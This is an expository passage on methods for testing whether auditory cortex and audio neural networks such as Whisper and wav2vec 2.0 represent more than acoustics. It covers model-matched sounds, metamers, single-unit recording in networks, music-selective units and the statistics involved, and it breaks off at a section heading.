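### The error measure and the result in human cortex

Norman-Haignere and McDermott made matched versions of 36 natural sounds, including speech, music and everyday noises, which they had selected to produce varied responses across auditory cortex. To keep the scanner's noise from masking the sounds, they played each one as five two-second excerpts, in random order, and scanned after each excerpt. They then compared a voxel's responses to the natural sounds (x) with its responses to the matched sounds (y), using the normalised squared error, or NSE:

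NSE = mean[(x − y)²] / (mean[x²] + mean[y²] − 2 · mean[x] · mean[y])

The denominator is the squared error expected if x and y were unrelated, so an NSE of 0 means the responses are identical and an NSE of 1 means they are unrelated.

They preferred the NSE to a correlation because a correlation ignores differences in overall strength. Suppose a voxel's responses to three natural sounds are 2, 4 and 9, and its responses to the matched versions are 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 0.97, which suggests that the reference accounts for nearly all of the voxel's response. The NSE is 0.65, because the response to the third sound has fallen by more than half.

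For an example voxel in primary auditory cortex, the NSE between responses to natural and matched sounds was 0.101. The NSE between repeated measurements of its responses to the same sounds was 0.094, so noise could account for nearly all of the error. For a voxel outside primary cortex, the NSE was 0.729 between natural and matched sounds but 0.082 between repeated measurements.

The same pattern appeared across the cortex. Norman-Haignere and McDermott used repeated presentations to estimate and correct for noise. The corrected error was close to 0 in primary cortex and close to 1 in some voxels far from it. The error was larger outside primary cortex in both hemispheres of all eight people they scanned most. The result was similar when they left out the intelligible speech, so comprehension alone doesn't explain it.

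Simpler references failed even in primary cortex, where matching only the cochleagram's statistics left large differences. This kind of matching roughly preserves how much energy a sound has at each frequency. Matching either temporal or spectral modulation reduced the differences, but only matching both brought them close to zero. Frequency explained only a small part of primary cortex's responses to natural sounds, even though the region is known for its frequency map.

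Outside primary cortex, the largest differences involved speech and music. An earlier study had summarised the responses of thousands of voxels as mixtures of six patterns, one selective for speech and another for music. The NSE was 0.45 for the speech pattern and 0.55 for the music pattern, compared with 0.06 to 0.26 for the other four. Matched speech still produced a stronger response in the speech pattern than other matched sounds did, so modulation probably explains some but not all of the pattern's selectivity.

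A high error shows that the reference fails, but a low error is weaker evidence that it succeeds, because each voxel pools many neurons and some could distinguish the two sounds without affecting the total. In electrode recordings from animals, filters of this kind do not fully explain the responses of neurons in primary cortex.

### What prediction alone would have missed

Norman-Haignere and McDermott also ran the more usual analysis on the same voxels, using regression to predict responses to natural sounds from the time-averaged outputs of the same filters. They tested the predictions on sounds left out of the fitting. The predictions were relatively good outside primary cortex as well as inside. A larger set of 165 natural sounds gave similar results.

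The matched sounds had the same filter averages as the natural ones, but the nonprimary voxels responded very differently to them, so those averages could not have driven the responses. The averages predicted well only because, in natural sounds, they vary together with whatever did drive the responses. Judged by those predictions alone, modulation would seem to explain most of auditory cortex.

The same kind of correlation may partly explain why deep layers best predicted nonprimary cortex in the study by Tuckute and colleagues. Norman-Haignere and McDermott raise this possibility about an earlier network of their own. As a stronger test, they propose synthesising sounds that match a network's layers.

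### The same sounds in ferrets

Landemard, Bimbard and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex*, provide some evidence against the idea that any higher auditory area may respond less to synthetic sounds because they are strange. They played ferrets the same 36 natural sounds, four ferret calls and matched synthetic versions of them all, and measured responses with the ultrasound method also used in the later ferret study of sound mixtures.

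In ferrets, the error stayed low throughout auditory cortex. It was 0.084 for an example voxel in primary cortex and 0.13 for a nonprimary one, compared with 0.67 for a human nonprimary voxel in the same analysis. The error increased less with distance from primary cortex in every ferret than in any of the 12 human listeners.

Speech and music matter less to ferrets than to people, so Landemard and colleagues ran a second experiment with 30 ferret calls. The error remained low, and only one of the three animals had a larger error for calls than for speech and music (0.14 against 0.042).

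One pattern of activity in the ferret cortex was stronger for speech than for other natural sounds. It was about as strong for matched speech as for real speech, so the modulations of speech were enough to explain it. With natural recordings alone, it would have looked much like the speech selectivity of human nonprimary cortex.

The ferret study also shows that an animal can distinguish natural sounds from matched ones even when the error between its measured cortical responses to them is low. One ferret moved more to natural calls than to their matched versions, so some part of its brain must have distinguished them, but the ultrasound signal from its auditory cortex barely differed between the two.

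Even the large human error doesn't establish that the cortex responds to words or meaning. Landemard and colleagues point out that human nonprimary cortex responds similarly to native and foreign speech, and that its responses to music don't require musical training. They say it detects higher-order acoustic structure, which a richer acoustic reference might capture.

### Running the test on an audio model

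The experiment is much easier in an audio model. A researcher runs each natural sound and its matched version through the frozen network, averages every unit's activation over time, and calculates one NSE per unit. The network produces the same activations each time it processes a sound, so no noise correction is necessary. The researcher can also use thousands of sounds, compared with 36 in the scanner, which is enough to calculate the error separately for speech, music and other categories. A unit whose activation never changes must be left out because the denominator of its NSE is zero.

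Researchers studying an audio model have to choose how to average over time. An fMRI voxel gave one number per sound, but each unit in Whisper's encoder has an activation every 20 milliseconds, or 500 for a ten-second sound. A researcher could match the filter histograms over the full ten seconds, over each second or over each fifth of a second. Shorter windows leave the synthetic sound less freedom to differ from the original. Norman-Haignere and McDermott note that the complete time courses of their filters are enough to reconstruct a sound with high accuracy, so matching the filters at every moment would produce nearly a copy of the original, and every unit would respond to both sounds in nearly the same way.

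The window length is therefore part of the reference model. If the window is about as long as a syllable, some words may remain recognisable in the matched sound, so a low error would not show that a unit ignores words. A ten-second window removes the words but also scrambles a lot of ordinary acoustic structure. No length is neutral, so it makes sense to report the error for several.

A unit that most people would call acoustic can also fail the test, and the reason is easier to see in a network. The prediction of equal responses applies to weighted sums of separate filter averages. A unit that is active only when two modulation filters have a high output at the same moment could have a large error, because matching each filter's histogram does not fix when their outputs coincide. Landemard and colleagues accept that different responses alone don't prove higher-order processing. In the human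 data, they rely partly on the contrast with primary cortex, where the error was small.

In a network, combinations of this kind begin in the first few layers, so some error is likely in almost every layer. If a layer's average error is 0.4 with trained weights and 0.35 with the random weights of the untrained control, most of the error probably comes from the architecture.

A network trained on speech or everyday recordings has probably never received anything like a matched sound, so low activations in a deep layer could mean either that the layer requires phonemes or that unfamiliar input disrupts the layers before it. (Overwriting activations with values the network never produces raises the same doubt.) Comparing sound categories can partly check for this disruption. Modulation statistics describe many environmental sounds much better than they describe speech, so the matched version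 of steady rain should resemble the original. If a deep layer still responds differently to the two versions of rain, the synthesis is a likely cause.

### Sounds matched inside the network

Histogram matching suits a bank of simple filters. To synthesise sounds for a layer deep inside a network, researchers can use gradients, which indicate how a slight change to each value in the waveform would change the layer's activations. The program uses these gradients to adjust the sound while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Olah's remedy of synthesising an input that activates a chosen neuron works the same way.

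Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used gradients to match a whole layer at once. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same colour. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one in a chosen layer. The synthesis starts from noise and reduces this quantity over 24,000 steps:

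‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A and A′ are the lists of the layer's activations for the natural and synthetic sounds, and the double bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. The match must be closer on three measures of similarity than expected from a million randomly chosen pairs of training sounds, and the network must assign the same word to both sounds.

Many layers set negative values to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so it provides no information about how to change the sound. Feather and colleagues solved this problem by altering the gradient calculation at the layer they were matching.

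A model metamer matches every activation in a layer at each point in time, without the averaging used for the sounds in the fMRI experiment. Matching modulation filters this way would nearly reproduce the original sound. Late layers of a word recogniser, however, discard so much detail that very different sounds can produce the same activations. If a layer's match is close, all later layers match too, as long as no connection bypasses it, but earlier layers can still respond quite differently to the two sounds.

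Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 two-second speech clips from two networks trained to recognise words, one of which was CochCNN9. Twenty listeners chose the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, but recognition fell sharply for those from late layers, which sounded like noise even though the networks still assigned them the right word. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified about 86% of the words in natural clips.

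A researcher might decode word identity from a late layer of CochCNN9 with high accuracy on natural speech. With the same readout, the researcher would also decode those words from some sounds that people hear as noise. The claim that the layer represents words would therefore be accurate only for natural speech, or for the network's own categories. A test set containing only recordings could not reveal this limit.

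Other networks also mostly failed to recognise these sounds, and the metamers they failed on were generally the ones people failed on. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a late layer ignores is specific to that network. Training a network on inputs with small changes designed to mislead it made its metamers easier to recognise, especially when the changes were made to the cochleagram, but many late-layer metamers remained unrecognisable. How well a network predicted fMRI responses across auditory cortex had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how recognisable its metamers were.

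Each person might also have invariances of this kind that other listeners don't share. Nobody can check this, because making a person's metamers would require as much access to their brain as researchers have to a network. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them. They also warn against reading too much into whether a model passes or fails the test. A system that merely copied its input would pass perfectly, and speech synthesised from time-averaged statistics is unrecognisable even though those statistics play a part in human hearing.

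*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that, for image networks, late-layer metamers of a single network remain unrecognisable. Metamers made to match several networks at once can look natural and be easy to recognise. If this carries over to sound, matching several recognisers at once could remove many of each one's oddities.

### When the property lies in the order of sounds

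For some properties, a researcher can design the sounds by hand. One example uses two groups of five tones, XXXXX and XXXXY. When XXXXY follows many repeats of XXXXX, its last tone breaks the pattern but also differs acoustically from the tone before it. When XXXXX follows many repeats of XXXXY, its last tone breaks the pattern by staying the same as the tone before it. In this second arrangement, a detector of acoustic change would respond to each XXXXY and miss the XXXXX that breaks the pattern.

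In *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025) played both arrangements to a wav2vec 2.0 model they had trained on 900 hours of speech, music and environmental sounds. They froze the weights, hid each tone in turn and measured how poorly the network identified the missing sound. Its error rose when the pattern broke in either arrangement. During training, this rise appeared after the equivalent of about three weeks of sound when the break was also an acoustic change, and about three months when it was not.

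Orhan and colleagues also used ten patterns of 16 tones, each built from two tones and ranging from simple alternation to nested, mirrored structures. The network received random tones, then a repeating pattern, then random tones again. The final random section used the same tones as the pattern, so the network could not detect the change from frequency alone. Error fell during the pattern, more slowly for complex patterns.

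The network might still have been detecting exact repetition rather than structure. Orhan and colleagues therefore repeated each pattern with a new pair of tones every time, so that only the arrangement stayed the same. Error still fell for most patterns, though not for the two most complex.

To find where this happens, they trained a linear readout on each layer to separate tones that broke a pattern from tones that fitted it. The test sequences swapped the roles of the two tones in each training sequence, so a readout that had learned particular frequencies would fail. Readouts from the first layers could detect breaks in simple patterns, but only readouts from deeper layers could detect breaks in complex ones. The result for simple patterns is harder to interpret, because a tone that breaks an alternating pattern also repeats the tone before it, and an early layer may be detecting only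 the repetition. The readouts also don't show whether the network uses the information to predict the next tone.

The design also required changing the network. The transformer in wav2vec 2.0 uses both earlier and later sound, so the original network's error dropped at the first tone of a repeating section, before any listener could have known that it would repeat. Orhan and colleagues restricted its use of later sound, and the drop then came during the second repetition, as it does in people. Whisper's encoder also uses later sound, so the frame at which a response appears is a poor guide to when the necessary evidence arrived.

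Copies trained only on speech failed every version of these tests, whether the sequences consisted of tones, syllables or environmental sounds. Music-trained copies learned the patterns fastest. Orhan and colleagues suggest that speech rarely repeats itself exactly, so training on it does little to make a network track repetition. A researcher who studied only a speech-trained copy would have found no pattern detection to locate.

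Artificial sequences can also affect a network in ways unrelated to the property being tested. When gaps between tones exceeded 200 milliseconds, the steps in wav2vec 2.0 that rescale activations biased its computations, and slightly different sequences could produce quite different activations. Two sequences intended to differ only in order should therefore have the same total silence, divided into gaps of the same length.

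## Recording every unit and replaying the same sound

A probe in auditory cortex misses most of the nearby neurons. Suppose a patch of cortex contains 5,000 neurons, and only ten of them respond to a melody whatever instrument plays it. A probe that records 100 neurons at random has a 2% chance of including any particular one. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the chance of recording at least one is about 18%. The researcher would have to record about 1,300 neurons to raise that to 95%.

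Recording only a sample of neurons also weakens negative results. If none of 100 neurons sampled at random from a patch of 5,000 responds to melody, the patch could still contain nearly 150 that do, because a sample of that size would miss them all about one time in twenty. In an audio model with 5,000 units, a researcher can record every unit and count the ones that respond.

### How much of a brain a probe reaches

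A sample of 100 is realistic, since each probe insertion in Leonard and colleagues' study yielded between 37 and 117 neurons. Nine insertions of a probe with 384 recording channels yielded 685 neurons in total, of which 420 responded to speech. The sample was also not random, because surgeons put the probe only into tissue they were already going to remove.

Newer human recordings are of similar size. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, recorded single neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes while people spoke. The total was 579, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026). Animal studies can record many more. Twelve laboratories together recorded 75,708 well-isolated neurons from 139 mice, according to IT之家's *比头发丝还细*, a Chinese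 news report on the probes that Leonard and colleagues used. In the same report, Stanford neuroscientist Tirin Moore says he used to record about 20 neurons on a good day with monkeys and now routinely records at least 100.

A probe can also be in the wrong region. The precentral gyrus, in the frontal lobe, is traditionally considered a motor area. In *Human precentral gyrus neurons link speech sequences from listening to speaking*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2025) found neurons there that were active both when people listened to sentences and when they spoke them. Researchers looking for speech processing only in the temporal lobe would have missed these neurons, however many others they recorded. A researcher with a frozen encoder can search every layer with little extra computation.

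### Noise, veins and tired listeners

A neuron's response to the same sound varies, so experimenters repeat sounds and average the responses. In 8.3 minutes of speech, Leonard and colleagues' patients heard ten sentences ten times each and another 100 once, so half of the presentations were of the same ten sentences. Averaging ten repeats reduces random noise by a factor of about three. Repeating a sound to a frozen encoder adds no information, so the researcher can use all the time for new sounds.

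Recording time is short in animal work too. The mice in *Sound feature representations decorrelate across the mouse auditory pathway* sat with their heads fixed for about two hours and heard 307 sounds, most half a second long. A network with fixed weights avoids problems that can arise during such a session. Tissue can shift around the probe, so that a neuron fades from the recording or another takes its place, and the animal may grow drowsy or used to the sounds.

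Finer scanning reduces the pooling in fMRI but doesn't remove it. In *Processing complexity increases in superficial layers of human primary auditory cortex* (2019), Moerel, De Martino and colleagues used a very strong scanner to get voxels 0.8 mm wide, small enough to separate the deep, middle and superficial parts of a cortex 2 to 3 mm thick. Each voxel still contains many thousands of neurons. Blood also drains towards large veins on the surface, which makes the signal there stronger but less precisely located.

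Moerel and colleagues compared two models of the responses, one based on frequency and one on spectrotemporal modulation. Both models predicted better towards the cortical surface, which the researchers attribute to the stronger signal there and not to the neurons, so they relied on the difference between the models. In primary cortex, the modulation model predicted clearly better than the frequency model only near the surface. The researchers interpret this as more complex processing in the superficial layers, but they can't entirely exclude the possibility that signal leaked in through the veins from neighbouring nonprimary cortex, in which case the map would put the processing in the wrong area.

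Each unit's value in a network can be recorded without mixing in signals from other units. But complete recordings are large, so researchers often choose to average activations over time before saving them. For half a minute of sound, Whisper's encoder blocks output 61 million activations, which take up about 123 megabytes at two bytes each, so a thousand such segments need 123 gigabytes. Averaging can make a unit that is active briefly at the start of each word look the same as one that is weakly active throughout.

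### Single-unit recording in a network

Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019), in *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, studied a network as physiologists study an animal, using what they call "single-unit recording". They chose amplitude modulation, the rise and fall of a sound's level over time, because physiologists have measured responses to it at every stage from the auditory nerve to the cortex. Some neurons fire in time with the modulation, while others fire more at certain modulation rates without keeping time. Closer to the cortex, neurons can keep time only with slower modulation, and the second kind of response is more common.

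Their network had 13 layers of 128 units and took the raw waveform as input. They trained it to recognise 18 kinds of animal and environmental sounds from 0.19 seconds of audio, which it did with 45.1% accuracy. They then played it eight-second stretches of white noise, modulated at different rates, and recorded all 1,664 units. For each unit they calculated the average activation and the synchrony with the modulation. The standard measure of synchrony is vector strength:

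VS = |Σ a(t) · e^(2πift)| / Σ a(t)

Here a(t) is the activation at time t and f is the modulation rate. The formula treats each activation as the length of an arrow that points to the current phase of the modulation cycle. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by the sum of their individual lengths. If a unit's activations at four evenly spaced points in the cycle are 6, 0, 0 and 0, its synchrony is 1. If they are 1.5 at all four points, the arrows cancel and its synchrony is 0. The average activation is 1.5 in both cases, so synchrony can detect tuning that the average misses. The average can also detect tuning that synchrony misses.

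No unit in the first two layers had a preferred rate. Synchrony to particular rates appeared in the third and fourth layers. From the fifth layer up, the preferred rates for synchrony became slower, and more units changed their average activation with the rate, as in the auditory pathway.

Koumura and colleagues mapped layers to brain regions by comparing the distributions of preferred and highest modulation rates among each layer's units with those among neurons in each region. They read the neural distributions off figures in published animal studies. Early layers were most similar to the auditory nerve and lower brainstem, middle layers to the midbrain, and late layers to the thalamus and cortex. Before training, no unit was clearly selective for modulation rate. The match weakened in the middle layers when they trained the network on shuffled labels or scrambled waveforms, and in the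 upper layers when they trained it to copy its input. A second network, trained on speech, gave much the same results.

The lower end of this mapping is less convincing than the rest. Where nobody had published a distribution for a brain region, Koumura and colleagues gave a layer a similarity of 1 if it had no tuned units and 0 if it had any. Three of the four distributions for the auditory nerve were missing, so the first two layers get a similarity of 0.75 to the nerve just because they have no tuned units. The mapping also holds only for modulation, not for hearing in general. Neurons in many auditory regions have one fairly sharp preferred frequency, whereas units in the network's upper layers had complicated frequency preferences with no single peak.

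In a follow-up, *Human-Like Modulation Sensitivity Emerging through Optimization to Natural Sound Recognition*, Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2023) gave new networks a listening test from human experiments. A simple classifier trained on one layer's time-averaged activations had to pick the modulated noise out of two or three. Fairly high layers gave detection thresholds similar to people's, and the same layers resembled the auditory midbrain and higher regions in animals. The study suggests that people detect modulation with the equivalent regions. This is an argument by analogy, linking human performance to animal physiology through the networks, and there are few human single-neuron recordings to test it against.

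Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) used the same approach for pitch in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*. An instrument's note contains a fundamental frequency and harmonics at multiples of it, and people hear the pitch of the fundamental even when it is absent. The networks received simulated auditory nerve activity and learned to sort speech and instrument sounds into 700 narrow classes by fundamental frequency.

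A unit tuned to 400 Hz responds to a 400 Hz pure tone, and also to notes with fundamentals of 200 or 100 Hz, because both have a harmonic at 400 Hz. A unit tuned to a pitch of 200 Hz should respond to every note with that fundamental, whichever harmonics are present. Saddler and colleagues measured each unit's responses to pure tones and to notes with four different sets of harmonics. They defined its pitch tuning as the average correlation between the pure-tone curve and the other four. In all ten of their best networks, pitch tuning increased with depth. The increase disappeared when they shifted the harmonics at random so that they no longer shared a fundamental.

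Training required the last layer to report the fundamental frequency, so its tuning to pitch is unsurprising. Its units' stronger response to notes with low-numbered harmonics is more informative. Pitch-selective neurons in marmosets respond the same way, although Saddler and colleagues never fitted the networks to neural data. The result clearly exceeds a frequency reference, but fundamental frequency is an acoustic property, and many people would still call these units acoustic.

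### Music-selective units without music

Koumura et al. and Saddler et al. measured how every unit responded to a chosen property. *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2024) instead looked for a special group of units and named it, which raises several new problems.

Kim and colleagues trained a small network on AudioSet, which contains ten-second YouTube clips labelled using 527 sound categories. They removed every clip with a music-related label, then checked the rest and excluded another 507 that contained unlabelled music. The network has four convolutional layers, followed by a step that averages each of the last layer's 256 outputs over the whole clip. These 256 averages are the units in their study, so each unit has one activation per clip instead of one per frame. They repeated the training five times from different random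 starting weights.

Each unit got a music-selectivity index:

MSI = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a unit's average activations for music and for other sounds, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clips. The score is the t-statistic for a difference between two averages. Kim and colleagues called the units with the top 12.5% of scores music-selective. They ranked the units on one set of clips and measured them on another, where the top units responded 2.07 times as strongly to music as to other sounds. The ratio was still 1.70 when they reduced the power of the music to a 64th of that of the other sounds, so loudness doesn't explain the stronger response.

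They also played the networks the 165 natural sounds from earlier fMRI work. The response to music was 1.88 times the response to other sounds in the networks trained without music, 1.61 times in networks trained with it and 1.03 times in the untrained control. It was 0.95 times in a bank of Gabor filters, which are designed by hand to each respond to energy changes at one rate and scale. The gap between 1.88 and 1.61 may not mean much, because the 165 sounds include only 70 seconds of music and the two kinds of trained network did not differ significantly on AudioSet.

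The next test used sound quilts. A program makes each one by cutting a recording into equal segments and reordering them so that neighbours join smoothly. Short segments preserve fine detail but destroy any structure longer than a segment. The selective units' average response was 0.768 for the original music, 0.775 for quilts with 800-millisecond segments and 0.599 for quilts with 50-millisecond segments. The other units' responses barely changed, and neither the untrained network nor the Gabor filters showed the same pattern as the selective units.

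Kim and colleagues conclude that the units encode the temporal structure of music on several timescales, as music-selective regions of the brain do, but the evidence covers only fairly short timescales. The response was reliably lower for music quilts with segments of 200 milliseconds or less, but not for those with segments of 400 milliseconds or more, and many single notes last longer than that. Some limit of this kind is inevitable because each convolutional output depends on a limited stretch of sound, and the network then averages those outputs over the clip. Rearranging longer stretches can therefore change the result only at the joins. Quilts of other sounds also lowered the response of the selective units, though the relation to segment length was weaker.

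A network trained on randomly shuffled labels could only memorise its training clips, and its top 12.5% of units responded about equally to quilts of all segment lengths. Sensitivity to segment length therefore seems to depend on learning features that generalise to new sounds. When Kim and colleagues removed both music and speech from the training clips, the top units still responded more strongly to music, by a factor of 1.77, but were less sensitive to segment length. The original network may therefore have learned some of its seemingly musical timing from speech.

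Finally, Kim and colleagues set the music-selective units to zero and tested how well the network detected other sounds. (The paper gives the number of silenced units as 16, although 12.5% of 256 is 32.) Performance fell more than when they silenced the same number of units with middle or bottom scores, or the units with the strongest average responses. The music-selective units were thus especially useful for detecting other sounds, so the label fits their responses but would be misleading about their function in this network.

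### What the Gabor score implies

Kim and colleagues also trained a linear readout to separate music from other clips. Its average precision was 0.887 with the network's 256 units and 0.828 with 263 Gabor filters. Average precision is 1 if the readout ranks every music clip above every non-music clip, and 0.266 here for a random ranking. The Gabor filters' improvement over chance is therefore about 90% of the network's. Most of the information about music in this layer is also available to a simple readout of spectrotemporal modulation.

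The selectivity ratios, 1.88 for the network and 0.95 for the filters, are not directly comparable because a network unit is a learned combination of many earlier values, while a Gabor filter works alone. The readout that scored 0.828 is a weighted sum of Gabor filters that tends to be higher for music than for other sounds. If that sum were a unit in a network, it would count as music-selective, even though it contains only modulation features and weights.

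The ratio also depends on a unit's baseline activation. A unit whose activation averages 2 for music and 1 for other sounds has a ratio of 2. Adding 10 to both averages leaves the difference unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1.09. An untrained network's ratio of 1.03 could partly reflect a high baseline, so it doesn't show that the network carries no information about music.

A fairer comparison would partition each selective unit's variance between all the Gabor filters together and a music label. A good second test would be to measure the units' responses to model-matched versions of the music clips. The existing evidence shows that training on non-musical sounds produced units that separate music more directly than single modulation filters do, but it doesn't show that these units respond to anything beyond acoustics.

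### There is always a top 12.5%

With complete recordings, a researcher can rank every unit by its preference for anything, and some units will rank highest by chance alone. If 256 units have no real preference for music and their MSI scores vary only by chance, with a mean of 0 (no preference) and a standard deviation of 1, the top 32 will still average about 1.6. Larger models produce more false positives. The 32 blocks of Whisper's largest encoder have 40,960 distinct units in total, so about 41 would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance even if none had a real preference.

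Measuring the chosen units on held-out sounds removes this kind of error, because high scores that arose by chance don't tend to recur. Kim and colleagues did this, although the network had already trained on the non-musical sounds in their second set of clips but not on the music. This seems to have made little difference, since the ratio with loudness equalised was 1.97 on that set and 1.95 on the other.

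A unit's preference can replicate on held-out sounds and still be trivial. If the music in a collection has steadier harmonics than the other sounds, even random filters may respond to it slightly differently, and they will do so again for new clips. The untrained network therefore needs its own ranking and its own top 12.5%, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

Neither check justifies the cut-off. A fixed percentage selects the same number of units whether the scores form two clear clusters or vary smoothly. Kim and colleagues provide some support for their cut-off by showing that the next three groups of 12.5% were significantly worse at separating music from other sounds. Publishing the whole distribution of scores would still be better, and it requires no extra measurements when every unit has been recorded.

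### Counting sounds or counting networks

In a brain experiment, a significance test usually assesses whether random variation between trials could explain a difference. A frozen network has no such variation. Koumura and colleagues write that a statistical test on a deterministic model "makes no sense", and they used fixed thresholds to decide whether a unit responded. The white noise in their stimuli was random, so they averaged each response over 16 different samples of it. The choice of sounds and the training run that produced the network still leave some uncertainty.

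These two kinds of uncertainty can give very different p-values for the same network.

| Study and comparison | What the test counts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: average response to music and to other sounds | 15,009 clips | 4.9 × 10⁻²⁷⁶ |
| Kim and colleagues: music-selective units' response to music and to other sounds in the set of 165 | 5 networks | 0.031 |
| Koumura and colleagues: accuracy and similarity to the auditory pathway during training | 100 snapshots of one network | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
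| Koumura and colleagues: the same two measures across designs | 39 networks | 0.0008 |

The first p-value means that the difference would almost certainly recur with other clips of the same kind, not that it is large. A randomly chosen music clip produced a stronger average response than a randomly chosen non-music clip only 69% of the time.

The second test cannot give a p-value below 0.031. If training had no consistent effect, each of the five networks would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go in the predicted direction with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The p-value is the same for a tiny effect and an enormous one as long as all five agree. For the ablation result, the paper reports a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹¹ from more than 1,700 paired scores and one of 0.031 from the five networks. The general claim that learning natural sounds produces music-selective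 units is about what training tends to produce, so the relevant sample size is five.

Accuracy and similarity to the auditory pathway were correlated at 0.84 across training snapshots of one network, and at 0.51 across 39 network designs. The comparison across designs is better evidence, because accuracy and similarity both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated.

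For a claim about one released model, such as Whisper, the sample size is the number of clips, because the claim does not extend to other training runs. The 1,500 frames from one segment are not independent observations, and a hundred sentences from one speaker are weak evidence about other speakers. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they record many neurons from a few animals. In the marmoset data that Saddler and colleagues used for comparison, the error bars were calculated over 50 neurons from three animals.

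### What exact replay takes away

Variation between trials, usually a nuisance, gives neuroscientists one of their best controls. Suppose a recording is halfway between "peach" and "beach", and a listener reports each word about half the time. The researcher sorts the trials by the listener's answer and compares the neural activity in the two groups. The sound was identical every time, so no acoustic feature can explain a difference between the groups, and the researcher doesn't need an acoustic reference model to rule one out.

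Exact replay of a sound gives the same answer every time, so a researcher can't compare replays that led to different answers. To get different answers to the same sound, the researcher has to change something else.

One option is to vary the context by putting "sandy" or "juicy" before the ambiguous word, which may change how Whisper transcribes it. But attention carries information from the earlier word into the frames of the ambiguous one, so those frames may differ because they contain traces of the earlier word's sound, not because the encoder has identified the ambiguous word differently.

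Another option is to replay the same sound and change the prompt, the text that Whisper's decoder receives before it generates a transcript. The encoder never receives this text, so its activations stay exactly the same. Any change in the transcript must therefore come from the decoder, so this comparison can't locate anything inside the encoder.

A researcher can also change the weights by training several copies of the model from different random starts, then comparing those that answer "peach" with those that answer "beach". This works better for layers than for units, because unit 40 in one copy has no particular relation to unit 40 in another. Adding a little random noise to the sound or the activations restores variation between trials, but the researcher's choice of where to add it may determine where the "peach" and "beach" trials first differ.

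### When the same sound gives different activations

Exact replay also depends on settings that are easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues' network contains two common components that behave differently during and after training. The first is dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step (20% in their network) so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. If a researcher forgets to switch it off after training, every run of the same sound gives different values, and some units appear silent when they are not.

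The second is batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread. During training, it calculates these from the sounds in the current batch, 32 in this case. Afterwards, it should use stored values. If it remains in training mode, a unit's activation for a dog's bark depends on the 31 other clips in the batch, so a unit could seem to prefer music only because of how the researcher grouped the clips. Each run also updates the stored values, so recording the activations changes the network.

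Randomness can also enter after the encoder. Whisper's usual decoding procedure samples randomly when a transcript looks unreliable, so two runs on a difficult recording may produce different transcripts from identical encoder activations. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes such a run repeatable on the same system.

Smaller differences come from rounding. A computer that stores numbers with about seven significant digits gets 0 if it adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, but 1 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch size, software or hardware changes, so the last digits of an activation can vary. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which word the model chooses when two have nearly equal scores. Running a few sounds twice, both alone and in a batch, shows how large these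 differences are. If the unaltered network's output varies by 0.0001, an intervention that changes it by 0.0001 has had no detectable effect.

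## Finding information that is spread over many units

Koumura, Saddler, Kim and their colleagues all scored units one at a time. Scoring every unit this way can still miss a property that depends on how units combine.

In an invented example with two units, unit A's activation is the loudness of the sound, plus 1 if the speaker is saying /b/ or minus 1 if the speaker is saying /p/. Unit B's activation is the loudness minus 1 for /b/ and plus 1 for /p/. Loudness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. It explains 96% of each unit's variance, and the best threshold on either unit identifies the phoneme only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A map of single-unit tuning would list both as loudness units. But A − B is 2 for every /b/ and −2 for every /p/, so subtracting B from A always identifies the phoneme. This is a distributed code, because the phoneme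 can be identified reliably only from both units together.

A unit can even help a readout without responding to the phoneme. If B's activation is just the loudness, A − B is still 1 for /b/ and −1 for /p/, because subtracting B removes the loudness from A. A researcher who ranked units by how well each one separates the phonemes would put B last.

Real speech models contain patterns of this kind. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, studied models that learn from recordings without transcripts, using speech in 96 languages. Subtracting a model's activations for t from its activations for d gives a list of numbers, one per unit, that represents voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. Adding this list to the activations for p gives those for b. Adding a larger multiple of the list gives more voicing, and the size of the multiple correlates with how strongly voicing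 is present in the sound. The information about voicing is therefore spread over many units, but this smooth correlation makes it weaker evidence of processing beyond acoustics, because the units may be measuring the sound rather than assigning it to a category.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, the same researchers (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) find that a frame's activations combine information about the previous, current and next speech sound. The patterns for the three positions are orthogonal (at right angles), so a readout can follow one without interference from the others. Loudness and phoneme are also orthogonal in the two-unit example, where A + B depends only on loudness and A − B only on the phoneme. Each unit's activation depends on both, so neither unit looks specialised.

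### Units, directions and dictionary features

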